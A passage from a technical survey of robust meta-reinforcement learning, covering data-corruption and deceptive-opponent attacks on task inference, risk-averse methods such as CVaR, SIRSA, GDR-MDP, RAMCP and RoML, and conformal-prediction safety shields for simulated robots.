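The damage depends on how much weight the encoder gives the corrupted data. Suppose PEARL's encoder has processed 100 genuine transitions and assigned each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An attacker then adds one transition to which the encoder assigns a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.01. The product of Gaussians gives this transition as much weight as the other 100 together, so the mean of the belief moves from 0 to 1.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Whether an attacker could find such a transition depends on the trained encoder.

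Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to false observations but leave this to future work. Another possible defence is to perturb the agent's beliefs during training.

### Tampering with meta-training

An attacker can also interfere earlier, so that the agent learns to adapt badly. Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on MAML, which learns a starting policy that a few updates can adapt to a new task. Their attacker intercepts the rewards that the simulator sends during training and multiplies them by a factor δ. In the main version of the attack, it changes only the rewards used for the adaptation step, which becomes

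new weights = old weights + α · δ · (gradient of the return),

where α is the step size. Training then produces a starting policy suited to these distorted steps. After deployment the rewards are honest, so δ is 1 and the same starting policy adapts badly. With a negative δ, the agent even practises adapting in the wrong direction. In one run with δ = −12.96, a simulated point robot searched the corner opposite its goal.

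Li and colleagues tested a persistent attacker, which changed δ at every training step, and an intermittent one, which waited for the agent's learning to settle before each change. The table gives the average return after one adaptation step with uncorrupted rewards.

| Training | Point robot, unknown goal | Cheetah, unknown speed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | −10.9 | −63.4 |
| Intermittent attack | −30.1 | −129.3 |
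| Persistent attack | −298.8 | −101.1 |
| Persistent attack with robust training | −11.5 | −63.3 |

The robust training, which made the agent's learning steps smaller than the attacker's, almost eliminated the damage. But the agent does not control how fast the attacker learns, and an attacker that also slowed down might regain its advantage. The experiments cover only two families of simulated tasks and one type of meta-learning.

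An attacker might only need to delete data, without altering any rewards. If they removed every episode with a dead engine from the lander's training data, the agent would have the kind of incomplete task list described in the previous section.

### Opponents who want to be misclassified

If the hidden context is an opponent's type, the opponent can mislead the agent by behaving like another type, without falsifying any data. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes the risk that an opponent plays one way at first and then exploits the agent's response.

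*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver believes the sender either makes random offers or wants to keep as much as possible. Rejecting a low offer can push a self-interested sender to offer more, but it has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver's best policy towards a random sender is to accept every offer.

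A sender that can predict the receiver's reasoning opens with a high offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then cuts them sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce a long run of low offers as any other sequence of the same length, so the receiver never corrects its belief. The deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

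In Alon and colleagues' remedy, the receiver tests whether the sender's offers look typical of each known type and whether its own total reward is within the range expected for that type. If no type passes, the receiver rejects all further offers. This hurts the receiver too, but it gives a sender that foresees the rejection a reason to make better offers. In the simulations, the checks reduced the gap between the two players' incomes. When the checks were too strict, however, the receiver mistook genuinely random senders for deceivers and lost reward.

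An agent can also protect itself by using evidence that the opponent cannot control. In a simulated game from *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen and How, 2019), an officer has to decide whether another player is an ally or an enemy. An enemy can mislead the officer by heading towards the allies' base first, then turning for its own base once it is out of reach. But the officer can also spend points on a probe that gives the right answer 80% of the time, however the other player moves. Catching an enemy earns 10 points and catching an ally loses 20, so the officer should catch the player only if it is more than about 67% sure that the player is an enemy. If the officer starts at even odds, a single probe that indicates an enemy is enough, but if the enemy's movements have already lowered the officer's belief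 to 20%, the same result raises it only to 50%.

Shen and How also found that an officer trained against a single opponent did well in training but not against a new opponent trained to beat the officer. Its average reward fell from −11.8 to −16.5. For an officer trained against a varied group of opponents, the average reward fell only from −13.2 to −14.4.

In poker, researchers have tried to limit the damage from a wrong model of the opponent. In *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a fixed allowance for departing from a safe strategy, and it relies less on old evidence when the opponent's recent actions differ from earlier ones. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent uses its model of the opponent to propose a strategy, calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and plays it only if that amount is within a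 set limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it cannot push the expected loss beyond that limit.

In Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, a perfect opponent could win 0.15 chips per hand against Li and Huang's agent. The same opponent could win 2.04 chips per hand against an agent that used the same model but mixed a safe strategy with the best response to the model. Across three small games, the checked strategies stayed within the permitted tolerance in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang audited. The calculation requires known rules and a game small enough to search completely, so it would be hard to apply to a robot or a car.

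## Policies that allow for a wrong estimate

An agent that fully trusts its estimate of the task fails when the estimate is wrong. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) describes policies that treat a single estimate of the context as certain, and their performance collapses as errors compound. Yu and colleagues found the same problem in their first estimator. However, an agent that guards against every possible task becomes too cautious. Xu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that treats every other driver as aggressive, whatever the driver has just done, so it waits until the road is clear and blocks traffic.

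In several methods, the policy uses the estimate but allows for an error of limited size. The methods differ in how they define that error and in what engineers must know beforehand to limit it.

### The worst case and the worst few cases

The most cautious approach is the max-min objective, which selects the policy with the best return in its worst context:

max over π of [ min over c of Gᶜ(π) ],

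where Gᶜ(π) is the return of policy π in context c. This objective ignores how likely each context is. In the earlier lander example, committing to the right engine mode earns 100, committing to the wrong one earns −100, and flying cautiously earns 40 in either mode. The max-min policy flies cautiously even if the agent is 99.9% sure that the engines are normal.

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) points out that the max-min objective also gives no reason to prefer one policy over another when every policy has the same minimum. This happens in some medical treatments, where a fatal outcome is unavoidable in the worst case.

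Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a less extreme criterion that averages the return over the worst fraction α of cases. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero. Suppose the lander's belief in normal engines is 0.9. If it commits to that mode, the worst half of cases consists of the 10% of all cases that crash and another 40% that land, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is (0.1 × −100 + 0.4 × 100) / 0.5 = 60. The table gives the CVaR of both policies for several values of α.

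| α | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to normal engines | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 | −100 |
| Fly cautiously | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An agent that maximises CVaR therefore commits if α is above one third. The choice of α determines how much average reward the agent gives up for better results in bad cases.

CVaR also equals the policy's expected return under the worst belief that an imaginary adversary could choose, if the adversary may multiply the probability of each context by at most 1/α. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double the probability of swapped engines from 0.1 to 0.2, and committing then earns an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, as before. A pessimistic objective such as CVaR therefore also allows for a wrong belief.

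### SIRSA: pessimism within an estimated range

Xie and colleagues combined CVaR with task inference in SIRSA (System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation). The agent starts each task with a rough range for the context, given by a centre and a width. Four networks take this range and the recent history as input, and each predicts the context. The mean of their predictions becomes the new centre and their standard deviation the new width. For example, if the networks estimate a load at 2.6, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.4 kg, the centre is 3.0 kg and the width about 0.3 kg. The agent repeats this at every step, starting from the latest range.

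The policy receives the state and the range. To train it, SIRSA draws N = 50 contexts from the range and uses a critic to predict the return in each. It sorts the contexts from worst to best and adjusts the policy to raise

(1/k) · Σ Q(s, a, cᵢ),

where Q is the critic's prediction, k = αN, and the sum runs over the k worst contexts. When the range is narrow, these contexts are all similar and the policy can specialise. When the range is wide, the policy has to do tolerably well in very different contexts.

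The width is only a rough measure of uncertainty, however. The four networks train on squared error, so if a history fits loads of 1 kg and 5 kg equally well, perfectly trained networks would all predict 3 kg. The width would then be zero, although the load could be either 1 kg or 5 kg. The networks disagree only because their training is imperfect, so their disagreement may not match the real uncertainty.

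### When inference helps and when caution helps

Xie and colleagues first compared pure inference with pure caution in a simulation where the agent is a point that has to move around a roundabout. The agent loses reward for touching the roundabout and for straying far from the direct route. In one version, only the agent's speed is unknown, and the agent can infer it after a single time step. In the other, only the size of the roundabout is unknown, and the agent has to touch the roundabout to infer it. The inference networks' error was 0.035 for the speed and 0.071 for the size.

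One agent inferred the context but trained for the average return. A second, more cautious agent received the initial range, never updated it, and trained on its worst cases. The inferring agent had the better worst-case return when only the speed was unknown, and the cautious agent did better when only the size was unknown. When both were unknown, the inferring agent tended to cut the corner too closely and hit the roundabout, while the cautious agent always left room for the largest roundabout in the range, even when the real one was much smaller. SIRSA usually took a route between these two.

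The main experiments used four simulated problems. For each of 20 new ranges, Xie and colleagues drew 50 contexts and recorded the lowest return. The table gives the average of these worst-case returns over ten training runs. "System identification" is the agent that infers a range but trains for the average return. "Single-set robust" is EPOpt, an earlier method that trains one cautious policy for all contexts and gives it no estimate.

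| Problem | SIRSA | System identification | Single-set robust | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 37.9 | 37.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 |
| Minitaur, a four-legged robot | 187.8 | 174.0 | 172.2 | 172.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,146 | 3,774 | 2,272 | 4,246 |
| Peg insertion | 83.4 | 73.7 | 43.2 | 78.2 |

SIRSA had the highest worst-case return among the methods not given the true context, and far outperformed the single-set method on the half-cheetah and peg insertion. Its lead over system identification is less certain. On the half-cheetah the gap is 372, with standard errors of 112 for SIRSA and 318 for system identification. On the Minitaur, whose mass and leg failures varied, even the oracle, which was given the true context, did no better than the single-set method. Xie and colleagues conclude that knowing the context matters less there.

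The oracle knew the true context but had trained for a high average return, so it is not an upper limit in these experiments. On peg insertion, its average return was 122.0 compared with SIRSA's 109.5, but SIRSA's worst-case return was slightly higher.

### How much of the improvement comes from pessimism

Xie and colleagues ran each of the robust methods with four values of α and reported the best result. This favours SIRSA over system identification, which had only one setting and so only one chance at a lucky result. The full figures also show where pessimism helped. These are SIRSA's worst-case returns:

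| Problem | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| Minitaur | 169.1 | 167.1 | 149.6 | 187.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,742 | 4,126 | 3,583 | 4,146 |
| Peg insertion | 81.1 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 73.5 |

At α = 1, SIRSA averages over its whole range and is not pessimistic. It got its best results on the half-cheetah and the Minitaur at this setting, so pessimism cannot explain its lead on those problems. But on peg insertion, its return at α = 1 was almost the same as that of system identification, and it rose by about ten points at α = 0.5. These results suggest that pessimism is most useful when the agent cannot identify an important context in time, such as the size of the peg.

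Pessimism without task inference did much worse. When Xie and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.25 for the single-set method, its average return on the half-cheetah fell from 2,718 to 1,478. On peg insertion, the method scored zero at α = 0.25. A policy trained only on its worst cases may fail to learn the task at all, and then its worst-case return is poor too.

### Wrong ranges and changing contexts

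Xie and colleagues also tested SIRSA and other methods on contexts outside the initial range, between 1.25 and 2 times its width from the centre. The returns of SIRSA and system identification fell more slowly than those of the robust methods that never update the range. This would be expected, since an agent that keeps re-estimating can move its range to include the true context.

In another test, the half-cheetah's mass, joint friction and joint failures changed every 50 steps, always within the initial range. SIRSA earned 4,913, system identification 4,277 and the oracle 4,580. A simpler method earned 4,698 without any inference, by averaging the policies for five contexts drawn from the initial range. SIRSA's lead over this method is larger than the error margins but is only 5%.

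With the widest possible initial range, SIRSA earned 4,281 on the half-cheetah, compared with 3,608 for system identification and 1,516 for the single-set method. The standard error for system identification was 468, so some of its training runs probably went badly.

In these experiments, the agent could identify each uncertain quantity either within a single step or not at all. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that if identifying a task took a planned series of tests, the agent would also have to balance exploration against caution. Drawing more than 50 contexts or using more than four networks brought no clear benefit.

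### A set of possible beliefs

Xu and colleagues allow for a range of beliefs, rather than a range of contexts around an estimate as SIRSA does. They also divide the tasks into groups, because some differences between tasks matter more than others. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a group z and then a task m from that group with probability μ_z(m). In their version of the lander, the engine mode determines the group, and each group contains one task with weak engines and one with strong engines. The agent keeps a belief b(z) over only the groups.

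The ambiguity set contains every belief close enough to the agent's own:

C(b) = all beliefs b̂ with TV(b̂, b) ≤ ξ,

where TV is the total variation distance and ξ is the size of the set. With two groups, the adversary can raise or lower each probability by up to ξ. The group distributionally robust MDP, or GDR-MDP, looks for the policy with the best return under the worst belief in this set. Its value satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that follow:

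V(b, s) = max over π of min over b̂ in C(b) of Σ b̂(z) Σ μ_z(m) E[r + γV(b′, s′)].

The sums run over the groups and the tasks in each group, and E is the average over the policy's actions and their outcomes in task m. The agent updates its own belief b to get the next belief b′, so the adversary affects how the agent values its options but not what it learns from the data.

Xu and colleagues assume that the adversary can choose a new wrong belief at every step, independently of its earlier choices, so the problem can be solved one step at a time. They prove that each application of the equation shrinks the difference between any two value functions to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating it converges to a single answer. However, the assumption adds pessimism, because the adversary can assume swapped engines at one step and normal engines at the next, which could never happen in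 a real episode.

In the windy lander example, the set changes the agent's decision. After one normal turn, the agent's belief in normal engines is 0.80. Without the set, it would commit, because its belief is above the threshold of 0.7. With ξ = 0.2, the worst belief in the set is 0.60. Committing at that belief earns only 20, while flying cautiously earns 40, so the agent flies cautiously. If its likelihoods are wrong as described earlier, with true chances of 60% and 40% instead of 80% and 20%, then 0.60 is the correct belief and the caution is justified. After a second normal turn, the agent's belief is 0.94 and the worst belief in the set is 0.74, so it commits.

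The set effectively raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.7 + ξ. If ξ is 0.3 or more, the lander never commits, even when it is certain of its engine mode.

### Training with perturbed beliefs

Solving the equation exactly is impractical for large problems, so Xu and colleagues approximate it while training neural networks. Each time a network learns from a recorded step, the method searches the ambiguity set for the belief with the lowest predicted return, shifting probability between groups in small steps that lower the prediction. The network then trains on that lower prediction. The adversary is used only during training. Afterward, the policy receives just the state and the agent's belief.

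The method was tested in three simulations. In one, a half-cheetah had one of its six joints fail and had one of three body weights, which gave 18 tasks, grouped by the failed joint. In another, three attackers played football against a defender and a goalkeeper, and the groups differed in the types of player. Passing to the wing and shooting was a good plan against one type of defender, but running straight into the penalty area was better against the other.

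One comparison agent trained with the exact group, and another trained with ordinary noisy beliefs. A third trained against an adversary that changed the agent's belief over individual tasks, without using the groups. Xu and colleagues then made all the agents' beliefs less accurate and measured their returns over five runs.

On the half-cheetah and in football, the GDR-MDP agent was consistently more robust to inaccurate beliefs than the others. On the lander, it did better than the agent trained with the exact group when the noise was high, and better than the agent with the task-level adversary when the noise was low. The lander's results varied widely because of the large penalty for crashing. Training with noisy beliefs alone added little robustness, which suggests that the adversary's choice of harmful errors matters, not just exposure to errors during training.

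At each step in these experiments, the software updated the agent's belief using the true group, or sometimes a random one in its place, rather than interaction data. This let Xu and colleagues control the amount of error precisely, but the agent's actions could not make its belief more accurate. The experiments therefore do not show whether the method works with the errors of a real context encoder, such as mistaking a data collector's habits for the task. They also do not show whether a robust agent would still test its engines before committing.

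The results depended heavily on the size of the ambiguity set, ξ. On the half-cheetah, increasing ξ up to 0.2 improved robustness, but values of 0.25 or more often made training unstable. Xu and colleagues used 0.4 for the lander, so a size that suits one problem may not suit another.

### What the ranking theorem shows

Xu and colleagues prove that the GDR-MDP's optimal value is at least as high as that of three alternatives. One assumes the worst group, another assumes the worst task, and the third, the flat version, allows for errors in the belief over individual tasks. They conclude that grouping tasks makes policies less conservative, and they use a small example to show where the higher value comes from.

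An agent chooses between two arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 5, and the risky arm gives 22 in task 1 and 0 in task 2. In group A, 80% of cases are task 1 and the rest are task 2, while all cases in group B are task 2. The agent considers the groups equally likely, so it assigns task 1 a probability of 0.4 and expects an average reward of 8.8 from the risky arm.

Suppose ξ = 0.2. An adversary that acts on groups can lower the probability of group A from 0.5 to 0.3. This lowers the probability of task 1 to 0.24, but the risky arm's expected reward is still 5.28, so the agent chooses it. An adversary that acts directly on tasks can lower the probability of task 1 to 0.2. The risky arm's expected reward is then 4.4, and the agent chooses the safe arm.

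The same budget lowers the probability of task 1 by 0.16 with grouping and by 0.2 without it. With a budget of 0.25, the group adversary could also reduce the risky arm's value to 4.4. The higher value under grouping therefore reflects a weaker adversary and does not by itself prove that the policy is better. The risky arm is the better choice if the true probability of task 1 is above 5/22, or about 23%, which holds if the agent's belief about the groups is off by at most 0.2. But the group version assumes that the proportions within each group are exactly right. If task 1 really made up only 60% of group A, and the probability of group A were 0.3, the risky arm would pay only 3.96.

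The difference in strength may also have affected the experiments. In the proof, the flat adversary can change the probability of every task by up to ξ, whereas the group adversary can move only ξ in total. Suppose a half-cheetah agent is certain which joint has failed and assigns a probability of one third to each of the three possible body weights. With ξ = 0.2, the group adversary can move a probability of 0.2 to other joints, while the flat adversary can move 0.6 by taking 0.2 from each of the three tasks.

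If training used the same limits, this could explain much of the flat version's instability. It avoided collapse only with set sizes of 0.01 and 0.05, and at 0.05 its adversary could move 15%. At 0.1, the next size tested, the adversary could move 30%, more than the group version tolerated. A fairer comparison would give both adversaries the same power to change the expected return. Grouping still has a practical advantage because it lets engineers focus the caution on errors that matter, such as mistaking the engine mode, rather than on the engines' power.

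### RAMCP: allowing for a wrong prior

Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, had earlier applied a similar idea to planning. Their algorithm, RAMCP, starts with a finite list of complete models, such as models of how a disease responds to treatment in different patients, and a prior probability for each. An adversary changes the prior within set limits, and the agent looks for the policy with the best return under the worst permitted prior:

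max over π of min over ζ of Σ b(i) ζ(i) Vᵢ(π).

Here b(i) is the prior probability of model i, ζ(i) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies it, and Vᵢ(π) is the policy's average return in that model. CVaR is the special case in which no factor may exceed 1/α. Because Vᵢ(π) averages over chance events within model i, the agent is cautious about which model is true but not about bad luck within a model.

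RAMCP solves this as a game between the agent and the adversary. It repeats three steps:

1. It simulates the agent's responses in every model to estimate their returns.
2. It computes the permitted prior under which those returns are worst on average.
3. It extends a search tree of possible actions and outcomes and uses the tree to improve the agent's response to that prior.

Each side's strategy is a running average of its responses so far. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version converges to the optimal robust policy. A faster version has no such guarantee but performed comparably in simulations of a bandit problem and patient treatment.

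In RAMCP, unlike in the GDR-MDP, evidence can outweigh the adversary. Suppose the lander's prior is 0.5 for each engine mode and the adversary lowers the probability of normal engines to 0.2. Three normal turns multiply the odds by 64, raising the belief from 0.2 to 0.94. Under the GDR-MDP with ξ = 0.2, the agent's belief after three turns is 0.985, but the adversary can still lower it to 0.785. It can do so at every step, however much evidence the agent collects.

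RAMCP's approach is better if only the prior is wrong, because the agent becomes less cautious as it learns. But if the likelihoods are wrong, more data can make the agent overconfident, and RAMCP does not protect against that.

The algorithm works only with a discrete list of models because its second step computes a separate weight for each one. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) adds that the algorithm assumes a particular parametric form for the uncertainty, which limits its use when the real dynamics do not fit that form.

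### RoML: training on the hardest tasks

Greenberg and colleagues change which tasks the agent trains on, but not its inference or policy networks. They maximize the CVaR over tasks, which is the average return in the fraction α of tasks where the agent does worst. The obvious method is to run a batch of tasks and learn only from the worst ones, but at α = 0.05 this discards 95% of the data. In their experiments, agents trained this way failed to learn any of the half-cheetah tasks.

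RoML (Robust Meta RL) samples difficult tasks more often. It runs a batch of tasks, trains the agent on all of them, finds those with the lowest returns, and shifts the sampling distribution towards similar tasks. If the agent does badly with heavy robots, the next batch contains more of them. RoML also tracks how common each task was originally, so that it can estimate which tasks belong to the worst 5%.

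Greenberg and colleagues also prove that meta-reinforcement learning avoids a known bias in optimising CVaR. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that optimises CVaR learns from its worst runs. Changing the policy also changes how likely those runs are, and if the agent uses a critic to reduce noise in its updates, this can bias the updates or even reverse their direction. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its worst tasks instead. The policy doesn't affect how often a task occurs, so the bias disappears and RoML can run on top of almost any existing method.

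One experiment used a simulated map with a short route over an exposed bridge and a longer, safer route. Rain made the bridge slippery, and the amount of rain varied between tasks. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell off. When trained with RoML, VariBAD took the longer route. The average of its worst 1% of returns (CVaR at α = 0.01) was higher, and its overall average return remained competitive.

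Greenberg and colleagues then ran 18 experiments on simulated robots, 12 with VariBAD and six with PEARL. In all 18, RoML raised the average return over the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks. The table shows some of the results for VariBAD, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Tasks | VariBAD | VariBAD with RoML |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, unknown speed | −202 | −184 |
| Cheetah, unknown mass | 1,072 | 1,259 |
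| Humanoid, unknown mass | 1,283 | 1,378 |
| Ant, unknown goal | −500 | −454 |
| Ant, unknown mass, head size and damping | 1,365 | 1,368 |

Some of the improvements were tiny, as the last row shows. The average return over all tasks rose in only five of the 18 experiments, so better results on hard tasks usually came with worse results on the others. The humanoid learned to cope with a heavy body by leaning forward so that gravity pulled it along.

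RoML may allow for a wrong estimate indirectly, because it trains more often on tasks where the agent's return is low. These include tasks that the encoder often confuses with others, if the mistake is harmful. The training mixture also affects the encoder's starting belief. Suppose an engine is dead in 1% of episodes and these are the agent's worst tasks. Dead engines then make up one fifth of the worst 5% of tasks. An encoder trained only on that 5% would start each episode with a 20% belief that the engine is dead, much as if RAMCP's adversary had raised the prior. The agent would then need more evidence that the engine works before relying on it.

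### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025), in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, applied the same principle to a transformer that reads a record of a system's inputs and outputs and predicts the system's response to new inputs. After a period of ordinary training, they generated 80 simulated systems per step and trained only on the 32 with the highest loss.

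After the same number of training steps, this reduced the prediction error on the worst 40% of test systems from 0.173 to 0.129, and the average error from 0.088 to 0.070. On recordings from a real system, the error fell by 1% to 10%. The transformer only made predictions, so these experiments do not show how much reward a control policy would gain.

Training the robust version took longer and generated more systems, so Rufolo and colleagues also trained the ordinary version for longer. The table gives the error on the worst 40% of systems for familiar inputs and for an unfamiliar type that switched at random between two values.

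| Training | Hours | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same number of steps | 17 | 0.173 | 0.604 |
| Ordinary, same training time | 29 | 0.141 | 0.810 |
| Ordinary, same number of systems | 40 | 0.121 | 0.854 |
| Robust | 29 | 0.129 | 0.547 |

With enough extra training, the ordinary version overtook the robust one on familiar inputs but became much worse on unfamiliar ones. Rufolo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training systems. Training the robust version on the worst 20% of systems instead of the worst 40% further lowered the error in the hardest cases but raised the average error.

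The transformer outputs both a prediction and its uncertainty, and the loss used for ranking and training is especially high for confident mistakes. Ranking and training on the size of the error alone raised the error on the worst systems from 0.129 to 0.145. Confident mistakes are also the most dangerous kind for an agent that acts on its estimates. In related work, *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses predictions of which tasks are risky to choose what to train on.

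*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) returns to the max-min objective. It searches for a policy with limited memory that does as well as possible in the worst of a set of models, each of which may also have a partly hidden state. In one small example with three models, the policies designed for a single model did well in that model, while the robust policy had at most a 2% chance of hitting an obstacle in any of them.

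*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) addresses unnecessary caution more directly. After a robot's dynamics change, it separates uncertainty that affects the return the robot can achieve on a task from uncertainty about mechanisms the task does not use. For example, a robot whose gripper may be damaged would not need to be cautious if its next task only required driving. This resembles Xu and colleagues' grouping, except that the important distinctions depend on the task instead of being fixed.

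### What engineers must know in advance

No experiment compares SIRSA, the GDR-MDP, RAMCP and RoML on the same problems, so their published returns cannot show which is best. The four approaches also require different information.

| Method | What it allows for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SIRSA | Any context in an estimated range | True contexts in training, an initial range for each new task, α |
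| GDR-MDP | A belief over groups that is off by up to ξ | Task groups, the proportions within them, a way to update beliefs, ξ |
| RAMCP | A wrong prior over known models | A complete model of every task, limits on the adversary |
| RoML | Poor results on hard tasks | A known task distribution, control over which tasks to train on, α |

Most of this information is available in a simulator, because engineers create the tasks, but it is much harder to obtain in medicine. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) considers treatment for metastatic prostate cancer, where hidden parameters govern how each patient's disease progresses. Researchers do not know the distribution of these parameters and can only sample from it, for example by fitting models to clinical data or simulating patients. The method therefore also allows for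 measurement errors and for changes in how patients respond.

RoML requires the least change to an existing agent, but it needs a family of distributions to sample tasks from. If each distribution in that family has a single peak, RoML can concentrate on only one kind of hard task at a time. If a robot struggles with both very light and very heavy loads, RoML might undersample one of them.

The size of the error to allow for is the hardest quantity to choose. The CVaR adversary multiplies probabilities, so it can change the agent's belief less as the agent becomes more certain. With α = 0.05, it can raise a probability of one in a million only to one in 50,000. This is appropriate if the agent's confidence is justified, but it gives almost no protection against the false certainty that PEARL's encoder can produce. An ambiguity set of fixed size does give that protection, but the agent gives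 up some return in every episode, including those where its belief is correct.

Neither kind of adversary can add a task that is missing from the list. The lander whose list left out the dead engine became almost certain that its engines were normal. With ξ = 0.2, even the worst belief in the set gives normal engines a probability of about 0.8, so the agent still commits to that task. Deliberate corruption can also move the belief much further than the set allows. In the earlier example, two false readings shifted it by almost 0.8.

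Engineers could estimate a suitable size for the set by testing the agent on held-out tasks. If the agent is right only 75% of the time when it assigns a task a probability of 0.9, a set of size 0.15 would cover the average error at that level of confidence. They could then check the finished policy on further tasks. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way to turn such test runs into a performance guarantee for any trained policy. These tests are informative only if the test tasks resemble those the agent will face after deployment.

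## Keeping safety limits while the task is still uncertain

A high average return doesn't show that an agent is safe while it is still working out its task. Suppose a lander guesses the wrong engine mode and crashes in its first episode, then lands in the next 49. With 100 points for a landing and −100 for a crash, it averages 96 points per episode, but a real craft destroyed in the first episode could not make the other 49 landings. The agent's estimate of the task is worst in the first steps, when it has the least data, and some published scores, such as PEARL's, exclude those steps.

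An early method for this problem was CARL, from *Cautious Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020). The agent practises in varied environments where failures do no harm, and trains several models to predict the results of its actions. In the new, safety-critical environment, it simulates each plan with these models and avoids plans that some of them predict will end badly. The models' disagreement is only a rough measure of uncertainty, as with SIRSA's four networks. Later methods set an explicit limit on harm and try to measure how wrong their predictions are.

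### Separating cost from reward

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a constrained hidden-parameter MDP. This is a hidden-parameter MDP with an added cost between 0 and 1 at every step. In most of their experiments, the cost is 1 if a robot comes too close to an obstacle or leaves a safe region, and 0 otherwise. The agent has to maximise its return while keeping its cost rate ξ below a limit δ:

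ξ = lim (1/H) · E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_H] ≤ δ,

where C is the cost of each step and the number of steps H goes to infinity. With δ = 0.02, the agent may be in violation on 2% of steps, or 20 steps in every 1,000.

With a separate limit, the agent cannot make up for a violation by earning more reward. But the cost rate is a long-run average, so any finite number of violations at the start has no effect on it. A light touch and a fatal collision also have the same cost of 1.

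### A shield that adapts to the dynamics

A shield is a runtime check that blocks or replaces actions it predicts to be unsafe. Kwon and colleagues' shield goes through these steps each time the agent acts:

1. If the robot is so far from danger that no single action could cause a violation, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the policy.
3. Predict the next state for each candidate.
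4. Subtract a margin for prediction error from the predicted distance to a violation.
5. Pick at random among the best-scoring candidates with a positive score. If there are none, take the candidate with the highest score.

The predictions come from a function encoder, which refits its coefficients to the transitions the agent has observed. The policy also receives these coefficients. The score of an action a is

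score(a) = ν(predicted next state) − 2LΓ,

where ν is the distance to a violation, Γ is a limit on the prediction error, and L is the most that ν can change per unit of error. The margin counts Γ twice because the prediction may misplace both the robot and the obstacle. For example, if L is 1 and Γ is 3 cm, an action that should leave the robot 8 cm outside the danger zone scores 2 cm and passes. An action that should leave it 5 cm outside scores −1 cm and fails.

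### How conformal prediction sets the margin

Conformal prediction calculates Γ from the model's past errors. Suppose the model has made 99 predictions, and its next error is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The next error then has a 2% chance of being among the two largest, so it exceeds the 98th-smallest past error at most 2% of the time. In general, Γ is the past error with rank

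(t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

where t is the number of past errors, ranked from smallest to largest, and δ is the acceptable chance of a miss.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it needs enough past errors to produce a finite limit. With δ = 0.02, the agent needs at least 49. If it had only 48, the limit would be the 49th-smallest error, which does not exist.

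A moving robot's errors are not exchangeable, because the robot keeps reaching new kinds of states. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which adjusts the margin in response to recent errors. It aims for the right frequency of misses over time, rather than a 2% chance of a miss at each step. During the first 100 steps of every episode, the shield collects errors without applying the margin, so the agent has no margin when its estimate of the task is least reliable.

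Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the cost rate:

ξ ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the check. The bound treats every such step as a violation. On the remaining steps, a violation requires a prediction error larger than Γ, which happens at most a fraction δ of the time. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.1, the bound is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.118, so it allows violations on 11.8% of steps even if the calibration is perfect.

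Nobody knows ε̄ in advance, since it depends on the environment and on where the policy takes the robot. The theorem guarantees only that it lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound allows a violation on every step. The proof also assumes that the shield finds a safe action whenever one exists, but the shield may miss one if it samples only a few candidates.

### Results with simulated robots

The main experiments used Safe-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in circles without breaking a safety rule. Two robots, Point and Car, each did all four tasks, with three training runs per method. Gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia varied between episodes from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. The comparison agents received the true values, while the shielded agents had to infer the dynamics.

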